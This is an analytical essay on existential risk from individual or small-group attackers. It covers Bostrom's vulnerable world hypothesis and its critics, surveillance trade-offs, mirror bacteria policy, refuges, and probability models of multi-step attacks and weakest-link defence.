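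The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical for a different reason. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responds to people who think that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer hacking are making small groups steadily more dangerous. He had never seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. It rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons come out about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. (One reader objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.)

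This is good evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since nobody could have predicted from a chart of bombs up to 1944 that one over a thousand times as powerful would follow. But individuals could not build the new bomb. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, and as far as anyone knows only states have ever had nuclear weapons. Small groups can afford other weapons, but none of those has yet brought a comparable leap in destructive power.

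The urn metaphor may make the conclusion look more certain than it is. In the metaphor, the colours are fixed and people draw blindly, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it. But real inventions change how dangerous other inventions are, so an earlier discovery can turn a later one from black to grey. Nielsen points out that fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials and fire brigades, and that whether a new molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters.

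Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the picture of technologies being drawn blindly from an urn. He argues that technologies grow out of earlier ones in steps engineers can trace, and that luck is hard to prove. Bostrom had anticipated some of this. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others. He also allows a vulnerability to close again once protection becomes affordable. With those changes, the urn no longer implies that disaster is inevitable. If the chance of a black ball fell quickly enough from draw to draw, people might never draw one, as with a yearly hazard that becomes less likely fast enough.

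No experiment could settle whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Nielsen notes that even if somebody invented a recipe for ruin tomorrow, that would not prove that its discovery had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and governance stay as they are, and he regards the two as ends of a scale. In his experience, many people assume the friendly end without arguing for it. That complaint is fair, but the arguments for the other end mostly show that we cannot rule it out. Premise 1 remains a serious possibility, but nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

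### Four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to stay safe if the hypothesis is true. For type 1, they are easiest to compare using the quantities in Sotos's model. The yearly risk is roughly E times P times the share of attempts that get past the defence.

The first is to restrict technology, which keeps E small or stops it from growing. Bostrom rejects a general halt, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours holding back particular lines of work, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce but would make nuclear power only slightly cheaper. He would also speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which strengthens the defence. If protection proves much harder to develop than destruction, this only delays the danger.

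Changing people's motives lowers P, but Bostrom expects this to do little against type 1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number of attackers required lies between the residual's new size and its old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual makes the difference in about 10% of cases if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and in about 5% if it spans six.

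In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P doubles the median survival time. The two results are consistent because the benefit of reducing a risk depends on how high it was initially. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, halving P cuts the risk over a century from about 9.5% to 4.9%. If the expected number of catastrophes in a century were 20, halving it to 10 would still leave almost no chance of survival. Bostrom's case is closer to the second example, since a type 1 vulnerability by definition makes devastation extremely likely.

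He is more hopeful about the first years of a technology, when perhaps only the staff of a few laboratories could use it and screening them carefully could make a difference. Motives also matter more in type 2a, where a handful of governments make the decisions. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

Preventive policing tries to stop the attempts without changing E or P. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that the system would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year.

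Policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose 8,000 people each made one attempt with a one-success technology that always worked unless someone stopped it. To keep the combined risk to 1%, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000. The threat of punishment lowers P among ordinary criminals, but not among people whom no punishment would deter.

Global governance helps against type 1 vulnerabilities by extending monitoring to every country, since attackers could prepare safely in any country that refused to monitor its citizens. Against type 2a, it could order states to give up their most dangerous weapons, which lowers E, or remove the reasons for striking first, which lowers P. Bostrom thinks near-perfect policing and effective global governance would together be enough against most vulnerabilities.

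### When the protection is the danger

Bostrom accepts that these two measures might help to create a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove, which would also be an existential catastrophe. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might stop for good, because there would be no rival state left to show that something better was possible. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving abroad.

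Part of Bostrom's reply is that he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He claims only that his hypothesis is one reason in their favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Ćirković defends him on this point against critics such as Hobson and Corry in *Existential security* (2023), and says that Bostrom's measures become more drastic only in proportion to the threat.

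A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. A system designed carefully in a calm period might make tyranny less likely, if it replaced a worse one that a government would otherwise build in a panic. Even if it made tyranny more likely, he thinks the protection might justify that risk.

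The low threshold for devastation is a problem for that last step. Suppose the chance of a type 1 disaster this century is 10%, and humanity would fail to recover from one such disaster in ten. The existential risk is then 1%. A surveillance system that prevented all of these disasters, but had a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would save a vast number of lives but raise the existential risk from 1% to 2%. Justifying the system by the weight of existential catastrophe requires Bostrom's stricter hypothesis, which he has not argued for. Hanson has a related worry, based on the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme and unlikely scenario that calls for more government, there may be another that calls for less, and it is very hard to weigh one against the other.

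Nielsen wonders whether surveillance has to be so dangerous. Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about most citizens, and he is surprised by how little harm such companies appear to have done to individuals. Past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that ran them, with little outside oversight, so he suspects that better designs are possible. His goal is "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for people's freedoms, but there is no design for it yet.

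Ćirković fears that surveillance and global policing could drift towards totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and so increase the number the policing was meant to stop. In Sotos's model, a system that stopped nine attempts in ten would not reduce the risk if it also made people ten times as likely to try.

Ćirković therefore proposes working on P directly, by resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence for how many real people would act as she does, and Ćirković calls for research on this. Bostrom's estimate for halving the residual also applies to this proposal. Ćirković answers that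 even a partial reduction gives us more time, and that many attacks would probably need several people to work together.

His other proposal is a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which would show where the dangerous branches are before anyone reaches them. He compares it to a mechanic's rough mental picture of how a car's parts fit together, which is usually enough to find a fault that the driver couldn't locate among thousands of parts. Governments could use such a map to avoid the worst branches, which would keep E at zero for those technologies.

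Attackers could also read a map of the discoveries researchers should avoid. Bostrom warns that studying a risk can increase it by producing dangerous information. Nielsen suspects that for some recipes for ruin, knowing that one exists may be almost enough to find it, and he urges scientists not to try to prove that any exist. Whoever drew the map would face the dilemma Szilard would have faced if nuclear bombs had been easy to make, because a warning precise enough to steer researchers away from a discovery might also help someone else find it.

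## Why extinction is harder to cause than a single successful attack

Someone who wants to kill everybody has to succeed in every place where people live, while humanity needs only one surviving group that can rebuild. The attacker therefore has to be lucky every time, which reverses the contest the Irish Republican Army described after it failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, by bombing her hotel in 1984. The IRA warned her that it needed to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, treat an attack on humanity as an extreme version of that contest, but the IRA was trying to kill one person in one hotel.

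Suppose humanity lived in 1,000 isolated communities, and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survived would be 0.99^1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. On average, ten communities would survive. The attacker would need a 99.93% chance of destroying each community to have even odds of destroying them all.

This is the formula for repeated attempts with the roles swapped, and it depends just as heavily on the outcomes being independent. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to destroy 98% of communities or all of them, and nobody knows which. Each community still has a 99% chance of destruction, but the chance that none survives is now about 50%. If there is even a 1% chance that all the communities rely on the same thing and fail together when it fails, the chance of losing everyone is at least 1%, over 200 times the original figure.

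A shared cause therefore protects civilisation when it makes attackers fail together, but does the opposite when it makes communities fail together.

### What one release would have to do

An attack starts in one or a few places, so something has to carry the harm to everyone else. The blast from a bomb weakens with distance. A single attack could be enough only if it released an agent that copied itself, or if it set off something much larger, such as other people's weapons. The harm would have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. It would have to spread quickly or go unnoticed, so that they didn't shut it out in time. The people it reached would have to lack any treatment or protection that worked in time, and any survivors would have to be unable to rebuild.

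In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague draws on biology to reach some of the same conditions, arguing that an agent with global consequences must be able to spread over large areas and must be new to the people defending against it. Lethality matters less than people tend to assume. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops it but hardly ever spreads between people, while COVID-19 killed well under 1% of those it infected but far more people in total. Smallpox would be easier to deal with than a new agent, because vaccines already exist and officials would know from the first correct diagnosis that they had a global crisis.

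Montague also argues that how an organism spreads depends at least 99% on its surroundings, including its hosts, so nobody could predict its spread from its design. Montague concludes from this that only a well-funded group deliberately trying to cause harm could produce such an agent. The 99% is a judgement, not a measurement, but if the conclusion is right, E is far smaller than an estimate based on the number of trained biologists.

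An attack could meet the condition of no recovery without killing everyone, if the survivors never rebuilt. Suppose that each surviving community in the earlier example had only a 10% chance of rebuilding. The chance that a given community either died or failed to rebuild would be 99.9%, and the chance that all 1,000 did so would be about 37%. The chance of extinction in the attack itself would still be 4 in 100,000, so nearly all the existential risk would come from survivors failing to rebuild.

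Nobody knows how likely survivors would be to rebuild, since no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which is a reason to think survivors could start again. They would have less easily accessible coal and oil than their ancestors did, but they would have libraries and a great deal of scrap metal.

### Bombs, diseases and computer attacks

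A single nuclear explosion would not directly cause extinction, because its immediate harm is limited to the region it hits. Kallenborn and Ackerman say a terrorist bomb in New York would be a catastrophe for the city, but would threaten humanity only as a "third- or fourth-order consequence", for instance by starting a larger war.

A full nuclear exchange would reach much further, because soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. In some models of a war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people die of famine. Around three billion would still be alive, some of them in places like New Zealand, which is far from the likely targets and normally exports food. The existential risk would therefore lie mostly in what happened to the survivors. Governments would have to launch the weapons, so this would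 also differ from a single release by a small group.

A contagious disease spreads by itself, which is why engineered pathogens are the usual candidate for a one-success technology. But killing everybody is much harder than killing most people. If all eight billion people caught a disease that killed 99.99% of them, 800,000 would survive. Recovery would not be guaranteed, because the survivors would be scattered and might have trouble finding each other. The disease would also probably not infect everyone, because people who see others dying try to stay away from them. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that traditional microbiology cannot overcome these barriers, but that modern biotechnology might eventually do so.

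Computer attacks can spread faster than any disease. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. It wiped nearly all the servers that the shipping company Maersk used to control access to its network. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network. Malware can reach only connected systems, and it would kill mostly by cutting off power, water or food. A year-long blackout of every electricity grid could starve whole cities, but it would do much less harm to the hundreds of millions of people who grow most of their own food, and engineers would be working on repairs throughout.

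These obstacles lower q, the probability that a given attempt ends in existential catastrophe. Such attacks are still intolerable, because many could fall short of that outcome and each kill millions or billions of people.

### What terrorists could do

In the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Kallenborn and Ackerman examine the groups that might try to cause existential harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman count a global collapse of civilisation as existential harm even if it isn't permanent, which is a lower threshold than the one for an existential catastrophe. They still conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause such harm in the near to medium term.

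Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that a handful of individuals want to end the world. Groups with that aim are rarer, but at present an attack on this scale would probably take a group. Its members would have to share an ideology that called for destruction. Some apocalyptic sects believe that a better world will follow this one, and a few extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. Kallenborn and Ackerman also mention a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, but they know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

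Some of these motives would limit the attack. A radical group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of its own people. Attackers with a plan like that have to keep at least one refuge safe, and whatever protects them might protect other people too.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microorganisms are the only existing weapon that terrorists could even plausibly make and use on their own to threaten everyone. They do not believe terrorists could get enough nuclear weapons. They put the immediate risk from self-replicating nanomachines and artificial superintelligence at zero because neither existed when they wrote.

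Terrorists might instead try to make states use their nuclear arsenals, by interfering with the systems that control the weapons or by staging an attack that one nuclear power would blame on another. They would then not need a weapon that spreads by itself. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this plausible but unreliable, because political and military leaders would have to react in particular ways, which they would probably do only during a period of high tension. They also discuss a plot to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, which would be "an incredibly difficult feat" and would probably require someone inside the organisation running a deflection mission.

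Sabotaging a defence against extinction would be much easier than causing extinction directly. If an asteroid were already on course for the Earth, someone who wrecked the mission to deflect it could cause a catastrophe without attacking anybody. The saboteur would not have to reach every community, because the asteroid would do that. Kallenborn and Ackerman call such attacks "existential spoilers" and find them more worrying than direct attacks, since modest skills might be enough.

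But a spoiler works only when survival already depends on one measure that nobody can repeat or replace in time. If terrorists broke up a climate summit, governments could hold another one a few weeks later. The asteroid that Kallenborn and Ackerman use as an example, 2022 AP7, is one to two kilometres across, and astronomers do not expect it to cross the Earth's orbit for centuries. (They describe it as large enough to destroy humanity. Elsewhere in the article they say that an impact of that size would directly kill "a substantial fraction" of the world's population, which is a different claim.)

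Terrorists might also raise the risk by accident. For example, after a deadly attack with an engineered pathogen, governments might restrict biological research so heavily that scientists lacked the tools to fight a later and worse pandemic. Even a fairly ordinary attack could lead to this, but only if a long series of other things also went wrong. Kallenborn and Ackerman call their comparison of the routes preliminary. It rests on argument and a few failed plots, because there has never been a successful case to study.

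### Mirror life

Of the dangers scientists have described so far, mirror bacteria probably come closest to meeting all the conditions. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might eventually be able to make one.

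In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* points out that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably evade many of these defences in humans, other animals and plants. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect them, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not eat them. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

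Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create any mirror organism unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. They wanted research aimed at creating one to stop, but work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, to continue.

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) summarises the warning about mirror bacteria as one of existential risk to humanity. Adamala and colleagues did not go quite that far, but the reading is understandable. Mirror bacteria would copy themselves, and soil, water and wildlife could carry them to people who had no contact with the outside world. The bacteria might not need to spread fast, because people could not just wait for them to die out. If they also killed crops and livestock, survivors would find it very hard to rebuild.

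Medicine would help only a little against mirror bacteria. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), few existing antibiotics would work, and there would be no vaccine at first. Scientists could probably develop new treatments for people, though making and distributing enough of them would be very difficult. Protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

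The main scientific reply is that mirror bacteria might not survive in the wild, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models populations with competition for resources and the limits of a mirror metabolism. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that, according to the modelling, natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

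A critic using the name "relman", apparently David Relman, who helped write the warning, pointed out in a comment on the annotation site Hypothesis that a population grows whenever its members reproduce faster than they die. Predators and hostile microbes kill huge numbers of ordinary bacteria, and mirror bacteria would avoid much of that killing. According to the comment, the preprint's own models allow an invasion once they include those deaths, although the preprint repeatedly concludes that ecology would "strongly limit" one.

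The disagreement is therefore about which handicap is larger. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond double once a day and predators remove the surplus, keeping the bacterial population level. A mirror strain that reproduced at half the normal rate would die out if it died at three-quarters of the normal rate, but would spread if it died at only a quarter. Nobody has measured these rates for mirror bacteria, because none exist. *Microbial Primer* (2026) recommends avoiding direct experiments and using the symmetry of the problem instead. Ordinary bacteria living on mirror-image nutrients face the same mismatch, so their growth gives some idea of how well mirror bacteria would grow on natural food.

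Even a convincing result about ponds and soil would not show what happens inside an animal, where the food supply and the causes of death are different. The ecological argument is a good reason to doubt the worst scenario, but it is not yet the compelling reassurance that Adamala and colleagues asked for.

Other critics worry more that the warning could hinder useful research. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, wants people to distinguish work on mirror molecules from mirror organisms, which are hypothetical and far in the future. Adamala and colleagues draw a similar line, so the dispute is mostly about the steps between molecules and organisms. WHO reports that some scientists would forbid anyone to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

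As of early 2026, no laboratory had reported a mirror organism that could reproduce, and WHO estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange called mirror organisms an extinction-level concern. He said some leading biologists, including George Church, another author of the warning, feared that AI could shorten that timeline to less than ten years. Wiblin suggested the problem was so hard that only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to make a difference.

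E is zero for now, and the aim of policy is to keep it there. That is a much better position than having to stop every misuse of a technology that many people already have. But it might not last once someone makes a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues warn that even if the first one had built-in safeguards, other people could remove them or repeat the work without them.

In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) stopped federal funding for several kinds of dangerous research on biological agents, including the creation of mirror organisms. According to the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. Some private funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. As of September, no government had banned the research by law, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*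 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

A ban in one country would leave others free to continue. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for a global forum to agree on "red lines" before the technology arrives. It warned that progress on mirror components could make the final step cheaper and open it to more people. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which has leaders from several countries, is preparing recommendations on how governments could prevent anyone from taking that final step.

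### Refuges

Remote communities give humanity some protection against contagious disease. In 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa had imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. Several Pacific island states avoided a large COVID-19 outbreak until 2022, after vaccines had become available.

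Those islands had a warning, but a disease that spread unnoticed might arrive before anyone closed the ports, so some people would have to be in isolation already. Suppose a sealed refuge changes its crew every six months, and a disease circulates for two months before anybody detects it. The chance that a crew change lets the disease in during that time is one in three. With two refuges that change crews three months apart, at least one is certain to stay clean. If the disease went unnoticed for six months, it would get into both.

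The crew must also stay inside for as long as the danger lasts, then rebuild with whatever is left. That requires enough people, a wide range of skills, and stored food or a way to produce it. A few years inside might be enough if the threat were a pandemic that ended when it ran out of hosts. An island would offer little protection against mirror bacteria that had settled in the soil, because birds and wind could carry the bacteria there even if its ports were closed. Only a refuge with its own air, water and food might work, and its crew might never be able to leave.

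Refuges, like other backups, should not share a weakness, such as the same air filter. Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend similar redundancy for other protective measures, such as extra seed banks and asteroid missions run by several countries, so that a saboteur would have to defeat more than one.

The value of a refuge depends heavily on the ethics behind premise 5. A shelter for a few hundred people does almost nothing for the eight billion outside. If extinction is bad only because it kills the people alive at the time, governments would do far more good by spending the money on preventing the attack or treating the victims. On Bostrom's count of future lives, a tiny increase in humanity's chance of survival would justify the refuge, even if everyone outside it died.

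## How many steps an attacker must complete

Before a weapon can reach every island and refuge, an attacker must make a plan, find the means to carry it out and avoid arrest. The attacker has to get every step right, because a failure at any point ends the attempt. The common saying that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time describes a long series of attempts fairly well, but not a single attempt.

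### Lucky once

The IRA's message to Thatcher is the best-known form of the saying. The bomb exploded in Brighton's Grand Hotel just before three in the morning on 12 October 1984, during the Conservative Party conference. RTÉ gives the toll as five dead and over 30 injured. Thatcher was unhurt. According to The Journal, the IRA claimed responsibility later that morning in a statement that began "Today we were unlucky". (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009), in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, quote a version that begins "Today you have been lucky".)

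The IRA threatened Thatcher but never killed her. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts that the police caught the man who had hidden the bomb in the hotel 24 days before the explosion, and that he went to prison.

The saying fits the politics of terrorism better than its physical effects. Arce and colleagues point out that people often judge a government by whether it stops every attack, so one success can undo the credit for any number of foiled plots. Spain's government was the favourite to win the March 2004 election but lost it three days after bombs exploded on trains in Madrid. The bombs did no damage to the other targets the government had protected, but voters stopped giving it credit for protecting them. With a one-success technology, the first success would destroy everything else the defenders had saved.

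### One attempt as a chain

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the arms company Lockheed Martin borrow the military term "kill chain" for the stages of an intrusion into a computer network. They count seven stages, from studying the target to stealing the data. The intruder has to complete all seven, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

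If an attempt has k independent steps and each succeeds with probability s, the whole attempt succeeds with probability s^k. Six steps at 50% each give 0.5^6, or 1.6%. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one success is then about 15% in ten attempts, 50% in about 44, and nearly 100% in a thousand. The table shows how these chances change with the number of steps, again with a 50% chance at each step.

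| Steps | One attempt | Ten attempts | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 94% | practically certain |
| 6 | 1.6% | 15% | practically certain |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 62% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

Both descriptions are true, and which one matters more depends on the number of attempts. Six steps will probably stop a handful of attackers, but almost certainly won't stop all of thousands. However, each extra independent step that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing doubles the number of attempts needed on average, so a defender who can keep adding such steps can keep up with a very large increase in attempts.

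In this six-step chain, an attacker would gain more from moderate help with every step than from having one step removed. Removing a step only doubles the chance of success, while raising the chance at every step from 50% to 70% multiplies it by more than seven, to about 12%. A defender who can hold the attacker's chance at one step to 1% caps the chance of the whole attempt at 1%, even if the other five steps are certain to work.

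This assumes that the steps are independent, and often they wouldn't be. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to complete every step and the other half can't complete any. Each step still has an average success rate of 50%, but half of all attempts succeed, instead of the one in 64 expected if the six steps were independent. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make a mixed group of attackers look much less dangerous than it is.

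### Failures that teach the defender

A failed attempt can also change the odds of the next one. Hutchins and colleagues describe three intrusions by the same attacker over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the first at the delivery stage and, while studying it, found a previously unknown software flaw. In March the attacker returned with new packaging and a new delivery route, which got past the earlier defences, but still used the same flaw. By June the defenders had protection at most of the stages, and at least one defence held in each intrusion.

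Attackers reuse tools because making new ones for every attempt is expensive. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that this repetition is a liability, and that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders". Their conclusion depends on defenders improving faster than attackers do.

Cumulative risk can be much lower if defenders learn more from each failed attempt than attackers do. Suppose the first attempt has a 1.6% chance of success and each failure teaches the defenders enough to halve the chance of the next. The probability that any attempt ever succeeds then never exceeds about 3%, however many attempts there are. This limit doesn't hold if the attacker learns as fast as the defenders, or if a series of unrelated attackers each try something new.

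The security specialist Bejtlich (2009) points out in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that after a break-in, the intruder leaves many traces, and the defender needs to notice only one to start responding. The further the intruder spreads through a network, the more likely somebody is to notice. This helps a company, which can remove the intruder and repair the damage. It helps much less against a weapon that does its harm on release, where the traces that matter are mostly those an attacker leaves while preparing.

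### Contests over several fronts

Economists have studied the same asymmetry with more exact assumptions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much people will contribute to something that benefits everyone. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits. If each family on a low island builds a dike along its own stretch of coast, the island's protection from flooding depends on the lowest dike. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

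Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little in both the weakest-link and best-shot cases, but that the shortfall tends to be much smaller with a weakest link. A family that neglects its dike floods itself along with its neighbours, so it can't leave the work to them. In the best-shot case, everyone can wait for somebody else to find the cure.

Weakest-link defence is harder than this suggests. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the reliability of the whole system depends on the member with the least to gain per unit of cost. If members differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system less reliable, because the highest cost in the group tends to rise. For a dangerous technology that people could develop in any country, safety depends on the country that finds prevention hardest or cares about it least. A refuge is closer to a best-shot good, since one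 surviving group might be enough. If Hirshleifer's result carries over, countries will be tempted to leave building refuges to each other.

Unlike a flood, an attacker may look for the weakest point in a defence. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) modelled a contest in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to win only one. Both sides simultaneously choose how much to spend on each front, and neither gets the money back. Each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total spending there, and the fronts are independent. They found that with many fronts the defender gains nothing on average, even with an advantage at each one, and sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

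Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta give the full solution in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (2018). Holding all n fronts is worth v_D to the defender, and one success is worth v_A to the attacker. If v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A, the defender always fights. The two sides' spending on each front is then in the ratio v_D to v_A, so the defender holds all n with probability (v_D/(v_A + v_D))^n. If v_D is smaller, the defender fights with probability v_D/((n − 1)v_A) and otherwise gives up every front.

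When there are four fronts and the defender's prize is 200 and the attacker's is 40, the defender outspends the attacker five to one and still loses 52% of the time. If the attacker's prize doubles to 80, the defender gives up at the start in one contest out of six and holds all four fronts only about 26% of the time.

The result is less gloomy when civilisation is at stake, because the defender may value success far more than the attacker does. Suppose there are a thousand fronts and the defender values success a million times as much. By the same formula, the defender holds every front 99.9% of the time and spends about a thousandth of what success is worth to it. But governments do not budget as though they valued survival a million times as much as their enemies value destroying them, and a fanatical attacker may value success very highly. The model also covers only a single contest.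 If the contest recurred every year, even a 0.1% chance of defeat would add up over the centuries.

Kovenock and colleagues compared this with a second model, in which the larger force always wins each front. In that model, the attacker attacks at most one front, chosen at random, with an unpredictable amount of force. When the defender values success more than n times as highly as the attacker, the attacker sometimes doesn't attack at all. To test the two models, they had 96 students play a game with four "boxes" to win or defend. In the second version, the students mostly attacked a single box, as predicted. In the first, the theory predicted attacks on all four, but attackers attacked at most one box more than half the time. Students spending tokens are weak evidence of how terrorists behave, but the result does suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one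 success is enough.

The timing of the defender's spending also matters. *How to preempt attacks in multi-front conflict with limited resources* (2023) analyses a contest in which one side has already committed a fixed budget, while the other can still raise any amount at a given cost. If the fixed budget is at least half the total value of winning, the side that committed it is certain to win every front, because an attack is then not worth starting.

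### When one success is too few or too late

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. The first nine include the saying that attackers need only one success, and the other nine include the point that attackers must get past every defence. Lohn reconciles these two claims in much the same way as the arithmetic above, by noting that an attacker has to beat all the defences within one campaign but can keep launching campaigns.

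Lohn then qualifies the saying. A failed attempt sets attackers back if it reveals their methods or equipment to the defenders. Some attackers face a deadline, for example when an attack has to coincide with an invasion, and then defenders may need only a few successes to delay them until the crisis is over. Attackers who want to stay inside a network, perhaps to spy on it, may have to break in again each time the defenders find and expel them.

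Requiring many steps helps against someone trying to end civilisation mainly because the attacker might be exposed along the way. Someone whose preparations are discovered is likely to go to prison, which could ruin the plan. Delays help less, because such a person would usually have no deadline and could wait years for a better chance. A contagious disease would also keep spreading after release, so the attacker would not need to regain access.

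Lohn notes that an attacker sometimes needs to complete only one step. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read other people's private data directly from ordinary websites, because the servers that every visitor could access also held everyone else's information.

The study also considers what would happen if AI allowed more attacks in the same amount of time. Defenders would have to lower each attack's chance of success just to keep the rate of intrusions steady, but they would also have more opportunities to trace the attackers and shut down their equipment.

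One of Lohn's examples shows how a weaker attacker might still beat a stronger defender. The defenders' AI system finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while the attackers' less capable system finds only a thousand. The attackers need just one that the defenders missed. If each of the thousand independently had a 99.9% chance of having been fixed, the attackers would still have about a 63% chance of finding a way in. But the stronger system may find everything the weaker one does, leaving the attackers nothing to exploit. Lohn doesn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth, and gives no single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence.

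### Who could get to the end of the chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson applied the idea of a chain of steps to biological attacks, comparing actors ranging from amateur "biohackers" to governments. In their model, powerful actors are rare and weak ones very common. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. The model implies that if an attack did occur, a powerful actor would probably be behind it.

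As a simplified example, suppose ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance of completing each step, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance, and every actor makes one attempt. If an attack takes six steps, about five powerful actors and 0.01 weak ones succeed on average. If it takes two steps, about eight powerful actors and 100 weak ones do. Successful weak actors outnumber successful powerful ones, on average, when an attack takes three steps or fewer.

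Sandberg and Nelson also found that as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. A technology that removed steps would therefore change both who is dangerous and how many dangerous people there are.

The ranking reflects only ability, and powerful actors may be much less willing to cause a catastrophe that would also affect them. If the ten powerful actors in the example were a thousand times less likely to try, the weak actors would be the greater danger even with six steps. In Sotos's terms, the chain reduces E mainly by excluding weak actors, and the overall risk then depends on how likely the remaining actors are to try.

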